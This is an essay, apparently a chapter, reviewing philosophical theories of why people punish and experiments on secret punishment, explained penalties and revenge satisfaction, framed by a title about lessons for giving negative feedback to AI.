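# Punishment as communication: the evidence from moral psychology and its lessons for negative feedback to AI

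## Why people punish: four accounts and what each predicts

To punish someone is to impose a hardship on them or show them disapproval for an act you judge wrong. Examples include a prison term, a docked allowance and a week of silence from a colleague. People punish in every culture, as Kłusek points out in *Status and Moral Education* (2024), but they find it hard to explain why.

Philosophers have mostly asked what could justify deliberately making a wrongdoer worse off. Psychologists took the philosophers' answers and asked which one describes what ordinary people are trying to do when they punish. One answer is that people punish to deter bad conduct, and another is that they punish to give offenders what they deserve. The other two are that people punish to make a kind of statement, and they differ on whether the offender has to understand it. Because these are different questions,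 a theory can be right about why courts should punish and wrong about why people do, or the reverse.

The definition above is broader than the one philosophers of law tend to use. They usually mean hard treatment, such as a fine or a loss of liberty, that an authority imposes for breaking a rule, though they disagree about borderline cases. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Permissibility of Punishment* reports that Susan Dimock holds that a court can victimise an innocent person but cannot punish one, while H. L. A. Hart counted such cases as punishment of a secondary kind. On the broader definition, a scolding is punishment even though it takes nothing from the offender, and so is a fine that the offender never discovers. Both cases help distinguish the four accounts.

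### Incentive and retribution

On the incentive account, punishment works by making offenders lose more from an act than they gain. The aim is usually deterrence, so people punish to make future offences less likely, whether by the same offender or by others. In *Folsom Transplant Blues*, a paper on a Massachusetts bill about organ donation by prisoners, Albertsen and Thaysen (2025) describe each punishment as deterring other potential offenders by helping to keep a threat believable.

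*Punishing to Send a Message* (Ryu and Sewell, 2025) describes two ways general deterrence can work. Negative prevention makes crime imprudent, while positive prevention strengthens the social norms against it, so that fewer people form the intention to commit it. Ryu and Sewell doubt that either can explain why anyone should punish a particular person. They imagine a justice system that punishes about 100,000 people a year but lets one offender off, a woman called Ava who hired a hit man. They argue that crime would hardly rise unless the public noticed. Their target is a philosophical theory, but the argument also has an implication for psychology. Punishing one offender in private is nearly pointless if the only aim is to deter others, though deterring that offender is still a sensible aim.

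Retribution means punishing offenders because they deserve it, regardless of the consequences. Ryu and Sewell, drawing on the legal scholar Adam Kolber, describe a standard view in which the wrongdoer's suffering or harsh treatment is valuable in itself and should match the seriousness of the wrong. The state must not knowingly exceed that amount. Albertsen and Thaysen also describe a version based on fairness, in which punishment makes offenders repay an advantage they gained by breaking the law. Neither version, in its bare form, requires the offender to learn anything.

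### Expression, which needs no listener

In 1965 the American philosopher Joel Feinberg published an influential article, "The Expressive Function of Punishment". Earlier definitions of punishment had mentioned only the hard treatment. Feinberg thought they left out what separates a punishment from a mere penalty, such as a parking ticket, the example *Punishment as Language* gives. In his view, a punishment is also a conventional way of expressing resentment, indignation and a judgement that the act was wrong, which a tax doesn't express even when it costs as much as a fine.

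Feinberg meant this mainly as a claim about what punishment is. Ryu and Sewell note that later writers used it to justify punishment, arguing that condemnation is a fitting response to crime and that a community that stayed silent would betray the values its law stands for. One of Feinberg's own examples is a former Texas law that permitted a husband to kill a man he caught committing adultery with his wife. Someone who thinks such killers should go to prison may be objecting to what the law declares on every citizen's behalf when it lets them go.

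Engen (2014), in *Communication, Expression, and the Justification of Punishment*, distinguishes expressing condemnation, which doesn't require anyone to hear it, from communicating it, which does. A person who screams "Help!" on a desert island has expressed a need for help but has communicated it to nobody. An expression's success depends largely on the person who makes it, while a communication's success also depends on someone else.

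*Rethinking Expressive Theories of Punishment* (Wringe, 2017) divides expressive theories more finely, by audience. Punishment may carry a message to the offender, which Wringe calls communicative, or to the society whose norms the offender broke, which he calls denunciatory. It may also express something without depending on any audience, as a person can write sincerely in a diary they keep hidden. Wringe favours the denunciatory view because legal punishment is a public matter. The denunciatory category also matters for experiments, because bystanders may still see a penalty that is kept secret from the offender, so it can still serve a punisher who wants to send them a message.

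### Communication, which can fail

The communicative account holds that punishment is meant, and taken, as a message that the offender should understand. In *Meaning* (1957), the philosopher Paul Grice asked what it takes for a message to get across. He distinguished the natural sense in which clouds mean rain from the sense in which three rings on a bus's bell mean that the bus is full. The second sense involves somebody's intention, and it is difficult to specify which intention.

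On Grice's definition, a speaker who means something intends an audience to believe it, and to believe it by recognising that intention. Course notes from the University of Washington use two cases to show why the audience's belief must depend on recognising the intention. Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, and a husband leaves broken china where his wife will see it. Both men may intend their audience to believe something and to notice that intention, but neither has told anybody anything, because the head and the china are enough evidence by themselves.

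Punishments can fall on either side of that line. A manager who trims an employee's bonus and leaves the payslip on a desk has done roughly what the husband did with the china. The employee learns of the loss but might blame a bad quarter. If the manager instead hands over the payslip, and the employee sees that the cut is meant to show disapproval of a lie they told, the employee has received a message by working out what the manager was trying to communicate.

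Antony Duff, a philosopher at the University of Stirling, has built the best-known theory of punishment on this idea. Duff's *Communicative Theory* (2024) describes a two-way process in which a political community calls an offender to account and conveys censure, and the offender's burden conveys an apologetic recognition of the crime in return. The earlier *Punishment, Communication, and Community* gave this process three aims (repentance, reform and reconciliation) and compared it to a secular penance. The offender must hear the message but stays free to reject it, because treating someone as a rational person means leaving them able to remain unpersuaded. Duff gives deterrence a secondary role because people probably need some prudential incentive as well.

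Jean Hampton's moral education theory, from a 1984 article, holds that punishment should lead the wrongdoer to give up the act for moral reasons and not simply to avoid pain (*Hampton's Educational Theory*, Pomona College course notes, 2024). Threats can control both animals and people, but people can also understand why a barrier stands in their way, and Hampton thought punishment should address that ability. On her view, punishment benefits the wrongdoer and is "done for him, not to him". Duff objects that most people who commit serious crimes already know that the act is wrong, or at least that others think so, and that what they lack is repentance. Others doubt that the theory can fully justify punishment. Dagger (2011), in *Jean Hampton's Theory of Punishment*, accepts moral education only as a plausible aim.

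Psychologists have adopted the idea to describe ordinary behaviour. Sarin, Ho, Martin and Cushman (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, state the central claim that people interpret a punishment as a signal, and that what it signals can differ sharply from the loss it imposes. Cushman, Sarin and Ho (2022) use the name *Punishment as communication* for their chapter on the idea in *The Oxford Handbook of Moral Psychology*. The claim is about how people think, so one can accept it without endorsing penance or believing that prisons improve their inmates.

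Engen's main objection to Duff and Hampton is that hardened criminals are the people least likely to take in a moral message, yet they are also the people most of us are surest about punishing. Duff and Hampton reply that punishment can be justified as an attempt to convey that message, even if the attempt fails. Engen answers that the case for attempting something normally weakens as success becomes less likely. There is little reason, for example, to sit a bar exam in a language you cannot read. Someone who jumps up and down outside the Parthenon, saying they are trying to leap over it but are certain they can't, is presumably joking, so it is not clear that people can even attempt what they know to be impossible.

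Hampton's reply to this argument, as one about justification, was that the community might owe every offender the attempt, as a form of respect. The argument is harder to answer when it is about motives. A punisher can always hope that even a sullen offender will take in some of the message. But someone who punishes an offender they know will never hear of the penalty cannot be trying to tell that offender anything.

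### A fine of 1

Suppose a colleague gains $5 by breaking a rule at work, and the others fine the colleague $1. The incentive and communicative accounts differ on whether the colleague will break the rule again.

If the colleague is a pure payoff maximiser, they look only at the money and treat the fine as a price. Breaking the rule earns them 5 − 1 = 4 and keeping it earns 0, so they break it again. If the others catch only some of the breaches, breaking the rule earns even more on average.

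Now suppose a colleague does not know whether the others mind about the rule, and would count doing something they seriously object to as a loss of 6. The colleague first thinks the odds are even, so breaking the rule is worth 5 − (0.5 × 6) = 2, and the colleague goes ahead. The others then impose a fine, which they would do nine times in ten if they minded and one time in ten if they did not. The fine therefore raises the colleague's estimate of the probability that they mind from 0.5 to 0.9. A second breach, with a second fine, is now worth 5 − 1 − (0.9 × 6) = −1.4, so the colleague stops. Of the total drop of 3.4, the fine itself accounts for 1 and the colleague's new estimate accounts for 2.4. A token fine of 0 would also have been enough if it were equally good evidence of disapproval, since 5 − 5.4 is still below zero.

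The numbers are invented, and changing them changes the outcome. A colleague who cares less, and puts the loss at 2 instead of 6, fully understands the fine but carries on as before. Duff would insist that a person can understand a message without being moved by it.

A colleague who stops after a fine of 1 might instead be a payoff maximiser who takes it as a warning that the next fine will be 10. So a change in behaviour after a trivial penalty is evidence against the view that people respond only to the penalty's immediate cost, but it does not by itself show that they have accepted a moral point.

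A large fine, such as 6, would not have shown an observer which kind of colleague this was, because both kinds stop at that amount. Ho, Cushman and colleagues make the same point about teaching in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019). When the lesson is only which of several levers to press, incentives and signals lead to the same behaviour, so an experimenter has to find situations where they lead to different behaviour.

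### Predictions

The accounts make different predictions about four changes to a punishment. For each change, the table shows what someone with only one of the motives should expect the punishment to achieve.

| Change | Incentive | Retribution | Expression | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The offender never learns of the penalty | Cannot deter this offender | Works: the offender still pays | Works: the condemnation still stands | Fails |
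| The penalty costs nothing | No effect | Fails: the offender has paid nothing | Can work | Can work if the offender grasps it |
| An explanation is added | Little change | No change | Clearer condemnation | Works better |
| The penalty is made harsher | Works better | Better up to the deserved amount, worse beyond it | Stronger condemnation | Better only if it makes the message clearer |

Experimenters have since tested the accounts in the first two rows, using hidden punishment in money games and penalties that signal disapproval but do the offender little or no harm.

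The first row has a limitation, because someone who wants only to deter an offender and someone who wants only to be understood by that offender should both lose interest in punishing once the penalty is secret. So if people still punish in secret, neither motive can fully explain why, but if they punish less, we cannot tell which of the two was at work.

A harmless penalty does separate those two, though philosophers would dispute the entry under communication. If the message is what matters, why add a burden to it? Wringe calls this the Hard Treatment Challenge, and Duff and Hampton both have answers. For Duff, the burden keeps the offender's attention on the crime for long enough to matter, and it is part of the apology. Hampton thought that disrupting the wrongdoer's interests prompts reflection on the harm to the victim. Neither would expect a harmless gesture to suffice for a serious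 crime. The psychological version of the account doesn't require a burden, and it predicts that a harmless penalty can be effective wherever its meaning is clear.

The effect of explaining a punishment is hard to test because even someone who cares only about their payoff must know what a fine was for to tell which act has become more expensive. A fair test therefore has to hold that information constant and vary only the expression of disapproval or the reasons given for it.

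Severity is the weakest of the four tests. Duff holds that the amount of hard treatment conveys the amount of censure, so an excessive sentence is dishonest as well as unjust. But retributivists also want worse acts to draw heavier penalties, and people setting incentives usually do too. Kłusek raises this objection to attempts to confirm Duff's theory from the sentences people recommend, because a finding that they punish planned crimes more heavily fits many theories. Kłusek also urges caution because, on Duff's view, repentance after the crime should not shorten the sentence at all, since the sentence should match the seriousness of the offence. So a punisher who relents after a sincere apology is behaving communicatively in the psychologists' sense, but is not following Duff.

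Each of these predictions assumes that people punish from a single motive, but they rarely do. A woman whose business partner has cheated her may want the partner to lose the money, to admit what happened and never to do it to anyone else. The theories also overlap. Some philosophers hold that what wrongdoers deserve is censure, which makes retribution and expression hard to separate. *Moral Communication* (2025), another handbook chapter, offers a communicative framework to settle the dispute between retribution and consequences. A failed prediction counts against the claim that one motive explains all punishment, but that motive may still be present alongside others.

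### Three claims about communication

People who call punishment communicative may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

One claim is that punishers want to be understood. This claim is about what they hope for and what satisfies them, so it could be true of someone who doesn't care what the offender does in the future. Someone on their last day at a job may badly want a bullying supervisor to understand the reason for their complaint, while fully expecting the bullying to continue.

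Another account is that people punish to change future behavior. This can be true even when the punisher doesn't care about being understood. Ho and colleagues describe a dog owner who buys an electric collar to keep the dog out of the flowerbeds. The owner wants the dog to behave differently but isn't trying to communicate anything to it.

The third claim is that people who are punished learn by interpreting what the punisher meant, not simply by adding up their losses. Ho and colleagues illustrate the difference with rewards. A two-year-old whose parents give out candy after a first success with the toilet might conclude that using the toilet is correct, or that it is a good way to get candy. The parents presumably hope for the first conclusion, but neither their hope nor their motive determines which one the child draws. An offender can infer a lesson from a penalty that someone imposed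 purely as retribution, and a punisher who wants to be understood may be dealing with a colleague who pays the 1, keeps the 4 and thinks no more about it.

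## Money games in which the offender never learns of the punishment

In a money game, an experimenter can let one player punish another without the other finding out. The offender still ends up with less money, but the penalty can't deter them or send them a message, so a player who punishes anyway must have another motive.

In most of these games, one player treats another badly, usually by keeping or destroying money, and then the victim or an onlooker can take money from the offender. The punisher doesn't keep that money and often has to pay to take it. Fehr and Gächter made the method famous in 2002 with a paper on "altruistic punishment", in which people paid to punish strangers they would not meet again.

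### The communication confound

*Folk Retributivism and the Communication Confound* (Nadelhoffer, Heshmati and colleagues, 2013) pointed out that results like that don't prove people punish for retribution, even though punishers who will never meet the offender again gain nothing for themselves by reforming them. In all the earlier work, the punisher could expect the offender to find out about the penalty. People might therefore have been paying to tell the offender that they disapproved, or that a norm existed, and not because they thought the offender deserved to lose the money. Communication was a confound because it was possible whenever punishment was, so either motive could explain the results.

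Nadelhoffer and colleagues ran three studies to separate the two. In the first, 74 people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, imagined a game in which a player called D could destroy up to $2 belonging to a player called G. The participants then chose bonuses for themselves and D. They could give themselves and D $4 each, take $3 and leave D $1, or take $2 and leave D nothing. Some read that D knew about the possible bonus and would know if the participant had cut it. Others read that D didn't know about the bonus and would never find out. The researchers found no difference between the two groups.

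For their second study, which had 41 participants, they therefore dropped the version in which D learns of the punishment, and they changed the sums of money. In the first game, D's cruelty could leave G with nothing while the other two had $4 each, so a participant who cut D's bonus might only have wanted a more equal outcome. In the new game, G started with $4, the participant had a fixed $2 and D was due to receive $2. If D destroyed $2 of G's money, all three would have $2, and cutting D's bonus would make the outcome less equal.

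The third study kept that feature and used real money, in tokens worth 12 cents each. Player B could destroy up to 10 of player A's 20 tokens, and player C could then take up to 10 tokens from B at no cost. Some Cs knew that B expected the tokens and would notice any loss, while the rest knew that B had never heard of the tokens. Again, people were no less likely to punish an offender who would never learn of the punishment.

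That result is surprising if punishment is mainly a message, but the samples were small. The third study had 180 participants in five groups, or about 36 per group if they were split evenly, and only two of the groups did any punishing. If 60% of people punished when the offender would find out and 40% punished when the offender would not, a comparison of two groups that size would detect the difference less than half the time. So the studies are better evidence that people punish offenders who will never know about it than that the offender's knowledge makes no difference.

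### Paying to punish in secret

*The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* (Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr, 2014) reports a larger experiment in Zurich that did find a difference. The 111 punishers were all men, most of them young, and each played 54 rounds with a different pair of strangers every time.

At the start of a round, the punisher and a bystander each had 5 Swiss francs, which they could entrust to a third player, the trustee. The experimenters multiplied whatever they entrusted by a whole number between 2 and 6. The trustee then decided whether to send back 0%, 25% or 50% of the money that had come from one of the two, while a computer decided what the other got back. People expect trustees in games like this to repay trust, so deliberately sending back nothing breaks a norm. The punisher then received another 5 francs and could spend any part of it to reduce the trustee's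 earnings by 2 francs for every franc spent.

Crockett and colleagues had collected the trustees' decisions in advance, so every punisher could respond to the same set without any deception. At the end they picked one of the 54 rounds at random and paid everyone according to what had happened in it. The trustee's payment came by post, with a letter stating whether the punisher had taken any money and how much if the round was open, and without the letter if it was hidden. Punishers had to pass a quiz on this difference before starting.

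The experimenters never told trustees how much they had received to start with or how much the computer had given back, so that trustees could not work out from their payment that money was missing. Suppose both players entrust their 5 francs and nobody gets anything back. If the multiplier is 3, the trustee keeps 30 francs. If the multiplier is 4, the trustee would keep 40, but a punisher who spends all 5 francs reduces that to 30. A trustee who receives 30 francs therefore cannot tell whether they were punished.

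People may also take money from others because they dislike being worse off than them, or because they enjoy taking it, and neither motive has anything to do with wrongdoing. To account for these motives, the computer chose both repayments in some rounds and the trustee had no say. A person who wants only to deter should punish unfair trustees more than fair ones in open rounds but not in the others. A retributive punisher should do so in hidden rounds as well, but not when the computer chose the repayments. Someone who is merely envious or spiteful should behave the same way in all three cases.

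The punishers paid to punish in secret. When they were the ones being repaid, they were more likely to punish an unfair repayment than a fair one, and spent more on punishing it, even in hidden rounds. They also punished unfair trustees more in secret when the trustee had chosen the repayment than when the computer had chosen the same one. Envy and spite can't explain that difference, because the sums of money were identical. It is the best evidence in this group of experiments for a retributive motive that doesn't depend on the offender learning of the punishment.

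But they punished more often and more heavily when the trustee would find out, especially if the trustee had sent back nothing. The difference in spending on punishment between fair and unfair repayments had a Cohen's *d* (a measure of effect size) of 0.99 when the trustee would find out and 0.74 when the trustee would not.

The results were similar but weaker when the trustee had cheated the bystander and the punisher was only looking on. Onlookers punished less often than victims and spent less. They were still more likely to secretly punish unfair trustees than fair ones, though the difference in how much they spent just missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = .052). Victims punished more than onlookers because they responded more strongly to a deliberate wrong, even in secret. Both groups spent about the same extra amount when the offender would find out. Being cheated yourself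 seems to strengthen the wish to punish the offender, but not the wish to let them know about it.

Crockett and colleagues also asked the punishers afterwards why they had punished. On a five-point scale, they gave deterrence an average rating of 3.06 and retribution 1.75. Those who said they wanted to deter had spent more on open than on hidden punishment of unfair trustees (a correlation of 0.417). But people's ratings for retribution were unrelated to how much they had spent on hidden punishment (0.017), or to anything else they had done. They may not have known their own motives, or they may have been embarrassed by them. A survey alone would have missed most of the retribution in this experiment, which is a reason to be careful with any study that only asks people why they punish.

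Crockett and colleagues treat the extra spending in open rounds as a measure of deterrence. Although the game would not be repeated, they point out that a trustee who hears about a fine in a laboratory may behave better outside it, and a public-spirited punisher might pay for that. They also concede that a letter from a stranger who has fined you is unpleasant to read, so the punisher may be paying to hurt the trustee's feelings as well as their finances. If so, some of the apparent deterrence is additional retribution. The punisher may also simply want the trustee to know why they were fined, a motive that neither deterrence nor retribution covers.

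### Giving up severity for an explanation

Molnar, Chaudhry and Loewenstein (2020) designed the experiments in *It's Not about the Money. It's about Sending a Message!* to separate those motives. They began with a hypothetical case. A partner has given you 85% of the work on a shared job, though you are both paid the same, and is about to receive a surprise $1 bonus. You can cut the bonus by any amount and attach one of four ready-made messages, or none.

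Of the 194 people who answered, 87% cut the bonus. The average cut was 76 cents, counting the people who cut nothing. Of those who made a cut, 63% also picked a message that gave the partner's unfairness as the reason. Only 8% told the partner about the cut without giving a reason. If people mainly wanted the partner to feel the loss, more of them might have chosen that option. A sizeable minority sent no message, including 23% of those who took the whole dollar. One of them said the partner didn't deserve an explanation, and another thought that sending a message along with the penalty would be malicious.

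Messages in that study were free, so choosing one doesn't show how much it mattered. In the main experiment, people had to give something up. Molnar and colleagues paired participants online and asked one person in each pair, the allocator, to divide up 50 dull tasks, each of which involved dragging an on-screen slider to a set position. Both would earn $1.50 however the tasks were divided. The other participant didn't know that the allocator could only give them 40 or 45 of the tasks. All 805 recipients included in the analysis therefore believed that their partner had freely chosen to be unfair.

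These 805 then learned that both partners would get a surprise bonus of $1, and that they could reduce the allocator's. They could leave it alone, cut it by 50 cents or cut it by 90 cents, and none of these choices cost them anything. The allocator didn't know about the bonus in advance, so someone who received 10 cents with no comment would have no reason to suspect a punishment. The severe penalty and the decision not to punish always came with no message. The moderate penalty came with a message that depended on which of four groups the participant was in:

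- no message at all;
- notice that the bonus had gone down by 50 cents;
- the same notice, plus the reason, which was that the allocator had been unfair to their partner;
- the notice and the reason, plus the fact that the partner had made the decision.

Anyone who wanted the allocator to learn something therefore had to choose the milder penalty, which left the allocator with an extra 40 cents. The table shows what people chose. Some of the figures are derived from the regression coefficients that Molnar and colleagues report, and one row adds up to 99 because of rounding.

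| What the moderate penalty told the offender | No penalty | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37% | 20% | 43% |
| Notice of the loss | 31% | 26% | 42% |
| Notice and reason | 34% | 41% | 25% |
| Notice, reason and the punisher's role | 32% | 34% | 34% |

With no message attached, 20% of participants chose the moderate penalty, making it the least popular option. That share rose to 26% when the allocator would be told of the loss, an increase small enough to be chance, and to 41% when the allocator would also be told the reason. The comparison between the last two groups is the most informative in the experiment, because they differed only in whether the allocator would learn the reason for the loss.

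The people who moved to the moderate penalty seem to have come from those who would otherwise have punished severely. When the message included the reason, the share choosing the severe penalty fell from 42% to 25%, while the share choosing no penalty hardly changed. Each participant made only one choice, so it's possible that a few severe punishers became lenient while a similar number of lenient people began to punish. The simpler reading is that about one person in six was willing to take 50 cents instead of 90 if the offender would know why, and that the explanation didn't persuade lenient people to punish.

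Participants cared more about the offender knowing the reason for the punishment than knowing who had decided on it. Mentioning that the partner had made the decision didn't make the moderate penalty more popular, and may have put some people off. The share choosing it fell from 41% to 34%, though a drop of that size could be chance. In the hypothetical study, a quarter of the people who sent a reason left out who had decided on the cut.

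The pattern held among the 242 participants who said the allocator's decision had made them angry. Of these, 16% chose the moderate penalty with no message and 51% chose it with the reason. Anger made people more severe overall, but no less interested in explaining themselves. The figures also barely changed when Molnar and colleagues excluded the 251 people, nearly a third of the total, who strongly suspected that their partner was a computer program.

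### More suffering, or better conduct?

These results can be explained in two ways without supposing that people care about being understood. One is that a message explaining the penalty makes it hurt more. Losing 50 cents is a small annoyance, but learning that you lost it because somebody thinks you behaved badly might sting, and a retributive punisher might count the sting as part of the punishment.

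To check this, Molnar and colleagues asked every participant how good or bad the allocator would feel after each possible penalty, on a scale from −100 to 100. People expected an allocator who knew about the moderate penalty to feel about as bad whether or not they also knew the reason. The average rating was −43.2 when the allocator learned only of the loss, −44.5 when they also learned the reason, and −45.2 when they learned both the reason and the punisher's role. Participants who expected more suffering were no more likely to choose the moderate penalty. A single scale from bad to good might miss the difference between disappointment and shame, but if people had wanted the explanation to cause extra pain, they should have expected it to make the allocator feel worse.

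The other explanation, that people were trying to improve the allocator's behaviour towards others, was partly right. Participants expected the allocator to treat other people better after the moderate penalty if it came with any message, but not after the severe penalty, which came with none. Those who expected more improvement from the moderate penalty were more likely to choose it, by roughly 10 percentage points for a difference of 50 points on the scale of expected improvement.

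Only about a sixth of the appeal of giving a reason came from this hope. In a regression without expected future conduct, giving the reason raises the probability of choosing the moderate penalty by 15.0 percentage points. When the regression controls for how much improvement each participant expected, the increase is still 12.4 points.

The test is imperfect. Participants answered the question about future conduct on a single scale after they had made their choice, and people don't always know what they were hoping for a minute earlier. If their answers measured their real hopes poorly, the regression would remove only part of the influence of those hopes, and the true figure would be lower than 0.124. But participants who had just chosen the moderate penalty might have persuaded themselves that it would do some good, which would make deterrence look more important than it was. The answers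 would have to be a very poor measure to explain away the whole effect.

So the wish to be understood is distinct from the wish to teach. Molnar and colleagues found evidence of both, and the evidence for the wish to be understood held up when they controlled for the wish to teach. Crockett and colleagues' label for the extra spending in open rounds is therefore too narrow. Their punishers who rated deterrence highly spent more when the trustee would find out, so some of the extra spending was probably meant to teach, but the rest may have been meant to make sure that the trustee knew.

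Researchers before Molnar and colleagues also suspected that punishers want to be understood, and had asked victims what satisfied them. Chicago Booth's *What Revenge Seekers Are Really After* describes a companion study of revenge stories posted online. The slider experiment adds a tradeoff, since participants could get the explanation only by giving up some of the penalty.

### Children

If adults punish in secret only because their society has taught them that wrongdoers deserve it, young children should do it less. Marshall, Yudkin and Crockett (2021), in *Children Punish Third Parties to Satisfy Both Consequentialist and Retributive Motives*, tested 251 children aged about four to seven. Each child watched a video of another child tearing up somebody's artwork. They could then punish the culprit by having an iPad taken away, but only if they also gave up their own.

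*Children More Willing to Punish if the Wrongdoer Is 'Taught a Lesson'*, a Neuroscience News article, reports figures from the university's account of the work. When the culprit would lose the iPad without hearing why, 26% of the children punished. They were "24% more likely" to punish when the culprit would hear that it was for ripping up the drawing. That could mean a rate of about 32% if the increase is relative, or about 50% if it is in percentage points, but Marshall and colleagues describe the increase as considerable.

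The culprit in this study knew more than the trustees in Zurich, because a child whose iPad disappears will certainly notice and may guess the reason. The comparison is closer to the one Molnar and colleagues made between notice of a loss and notice with a reason, and it had the same result. That result doesn't show whether the children wanted to be understood or wanted the culprit to behave better next time, because either aim requires the culprit to know what the penalty was for.

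A German experiment with older children came closer to full secrecy. In *The Motivational Basis of Third-Party Punishment in Children* (Twardawski and Hilbig, 2020), 238 schoolchildren aged 9 to 12 imagined a game in which one child shares piggy banks with another. In three of the four rounds, the first child gave away only two out of ten. Participants could spend up to 10 coins, and each coin took two from the unfair child. The piggy banks held random numbers of coins, so the unfair child couldn't detect a punishment without being told.

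When nobody would learn of the punishment, the children spent 5.10 coins on average. They spent 6.18 when the unfair child would learn of it, and 6.38 when a bystander would learn of it but the unfair child would not. The last result counts against the view that the message in a punishment must be for the offender. The children were willing to spend extra to inform a bystander, even though the offender could neither understand the punishment nor feel hurt by it. This fits Wringe's denunciatory view better than Duff's communicative one.

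In the fourth round, the child with the piggy banks shared them fairly but ended up with more coins by luck, and participants still spent 4.55 coins to take some away. So a wish to even things out seems to explain most of the 5.10 coins they spent in secret on the unfair child, and only about half a coin seems to be retribution for the unfairness.

Twardawski and Hilbig did not use real coins. To keep the game simple, they gave every child the rounds in the same order, with the lucky round first, then hidden, private and public punishment. Average spending rose from each round to the next, but some of the increase could have come from children becoming more engaged in the task, or guessing that each change in the rules called for a change in their answer. Marshall and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing separate groups of children.

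### Do people punish for retribution alone?

Crockett and colleagues conclude that people will pay for pure retribution. Molnar and colleagues say they found very little evidence of it. The two groups mean different things by pure retribution, so both can be right.

Crockett and colleagues consider a person to be motivated by retribution if they take money from someone who deliberately broke a norm and will never find out about the punishment. Molnar and colleagues define retribution as wanting the offender to *suffer*, and an offender who doesn't know about a loss doesn't suffer from it. They classify secret penalties as distributive justice, the wish to restore a fair division of money. In their own study, 63% of participants in the group with no messages cut the bonus of an allocator who would never know, which Crockett and colleagues might well have called retribution.

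If desert is all that matters, the offender doesn't have to feel anything, and secret penalties can count as retribution. But not all of them do, because some people only want to make outcomes more equal. In the slider experiment, a participant with 40 sliders earned $2.50 including the bonus, or about 6 cents a slider, while an allocator with 10 sliders still earned 16 cents a slider after the severe penalty. Someone who cared only about fair pay for work therefore had good reason to choose the severe penalty, whatever the allocator deserved. Molnar and colleagues had no condition in which a computer divided up the work, so their experiment can't separate these motives. Crockett and colleagues' experiment could, and its participants punished unfairness more when it was deliberate, even in secret.

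There is a smaller disagreement about whether people punish to make the offender feel bad. Crockett and colleagues thought this motive might account for some of the extra spending in open rounds. Molnar and colleagues tested it by adding notice of the loss, and concluded that it had a limited role because the moderate penalty rose by only 6 points. But the margin of error on that figure runs from about −3 to 15 points, which overlaps a good deal with the range of about 6 to 24 for the effect of adding the reason. The experiment gives solid evidence that people value giving a reason, but not that they are indifferent to making the offender feel the loss. Among the angry participants, notice of the loss alone raised the moderate penalty from 16% to 29%, which is at least a hint that they cared about it.

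In all of the experiments with adults, the punishments were hidden from the offender but not from the researchers, who recorded every choice. Participants might therefore have punished to show the experimenter, or themselves, that they don't put up with cheating. Twardawski and Hilbig's bystander condition gives this doubt some weight, since the children in it spent more on punishment when somebody other than the offender would know. Crockett and colleagues showed that people punish even when the offender won't find out. It is harder to test whether they would punish without any audience, because researchers have to record the choices to study them.

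Habit is another possibility. In everyday life, the people we punish usually notice. Someone who has learned over many years to penalise cheating may go on doing so in a laboratory where the penalty can't have its usual effect, even after passing a quiz on the rules. Their motive at that moment could still be retributive, in that they want the cheat to lose money and aren't thinking about the future. But they might have acquired that motive because punishing cheats usually changes their behaviour. Crockett and colleagues make a related point about evolution. In most models of how punishment evolved, it works by leaving uncooperative individuals worse off, so that there are fewer of them in later generations, whether or not they know they were punished.

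The sums were also tiny. A punisher in Zurich could spend at most 5 francs in a round, and an offender in the other paid games with adults could lose at most $1.20. Giving up 40 cents of a stranger's penalty in return for an explanation is much easier than accepting a shorter sentence for someone who has attacked you, and these results don't show whether people would make the trade when the stakes are that high. The players also had no past or future together. A tenant may report a landlord secretly for fear of eviction, even though they would have loved to explain. Nobody could retaliate in the games, so the choice between open and hidden punishment showed what people wanted when explaining themselves was safe. It often isn't safe between people who know each other, and a punishment kept secret out of fear would look exactly like one from somebody who didn't care whether the offender understood.

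## What victims say satisfies them after taking revenge

Another way to learn what punishers want is to ask them how they feel afterwards. If they were trying to send the offender a message, they should be satisfied only when the offender understands it. Most researchers who have asked punishers this have studied revenge, which In-Mind's *When does revenge taste sweet?* defines as harming someone in return for a perceived wrong. Revenge in this sense is punishment by the victim, and it can be as mild as taking a few raffle tickets from a stranger.

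Before these researchers could ask what makes revenge satisfying, they had to deal with evidence that it often isn't.

### The letdown

In *The paradoxical consequences of revenge* (2008), the psychologists Kevin Carlsmith, Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert report three studies of how people feel after punishing. APS Observer's *The Complicated Psychology of Revenge* (2011) describes the game they used, in which four players each had a dollar to keep or put into a shared pot. The researchers added 40% to the pot and divided it equally among all four. If everyone contributed, each player finished with $1.40. If three contributed and the fourth kept the dollar, the three finished with $1.05 each and the free rider with $2.05.

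The researchers secretly controlled one player and made that player a free rider. Some participants could then pay a small fee to reduce the free rider's earnings. Others learned about the free riding but couldn't punish it. A third group couldn't either, but predicted how they would feel if they could.

The punishers felt worse than this third group predicted, and worse than the people who had no chance to punish. Ten minutes later they were still brooding about the free rider more than the others were. Carlsmith suggests that people who can't take revenge have to turn their attention to something else, while those who can take revenge unintentionally prolong an unpleasant episode. People also underestimated how different punishing someone feels from watching someone else do it.

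A Swiss brain-imaging study from 2004 is better evidence that people look forward to revenge than that they enjoy having taken it. Researchers scanned victims of a selfish partner during the minute in which they decided whether to punish the partner. As the victims considered it, activity rose in the caudate nucleus, a part of the brain that processes rewards.

Victims may not expect much satisfaction from revenge. *Developing conceptions of forgiveness across the lifespan* asked children, adolescents and adults how likely a victim was to feel good after forgiving the offender, punishing them or doing nothing. The average ratings were 0.71 for forgiving, −0.72 for punishing and −1.05 for doing nothing, with negative numbers meaning "unlikely". So people thought a victim was only a little more likely to feel good after punishing than after doing nothing. However, they were judging somebody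 else's feelings, and it is easier to recommend forgiveness when you weren't the one harmed.

Later experiments found a mixture of feelings. *Make no mistake, revenge is (bitter)sweet, study confirms* (Everding, 2016) describes research in which people rated their moods after reading about the killing of Osama bin Laden as retaliation for the attacks of 11 September 2001. *Revenge is sweet* (Warren, 2021) reports that Andreas Eder's group at the University of Würzburg also found both pleasure and a bitter aftertaste. In a follow-up, according to the German science news service idw, people who wanted revenge reacted positively to taking it, but even more positively when nobody was punished.

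### Suffering or understanding

The German psychologist Mario Gollwitzer accepted that revenge usually disappoints and wanted to know why it sometimes doesn't. He and several co-authors tested two hypotheses.

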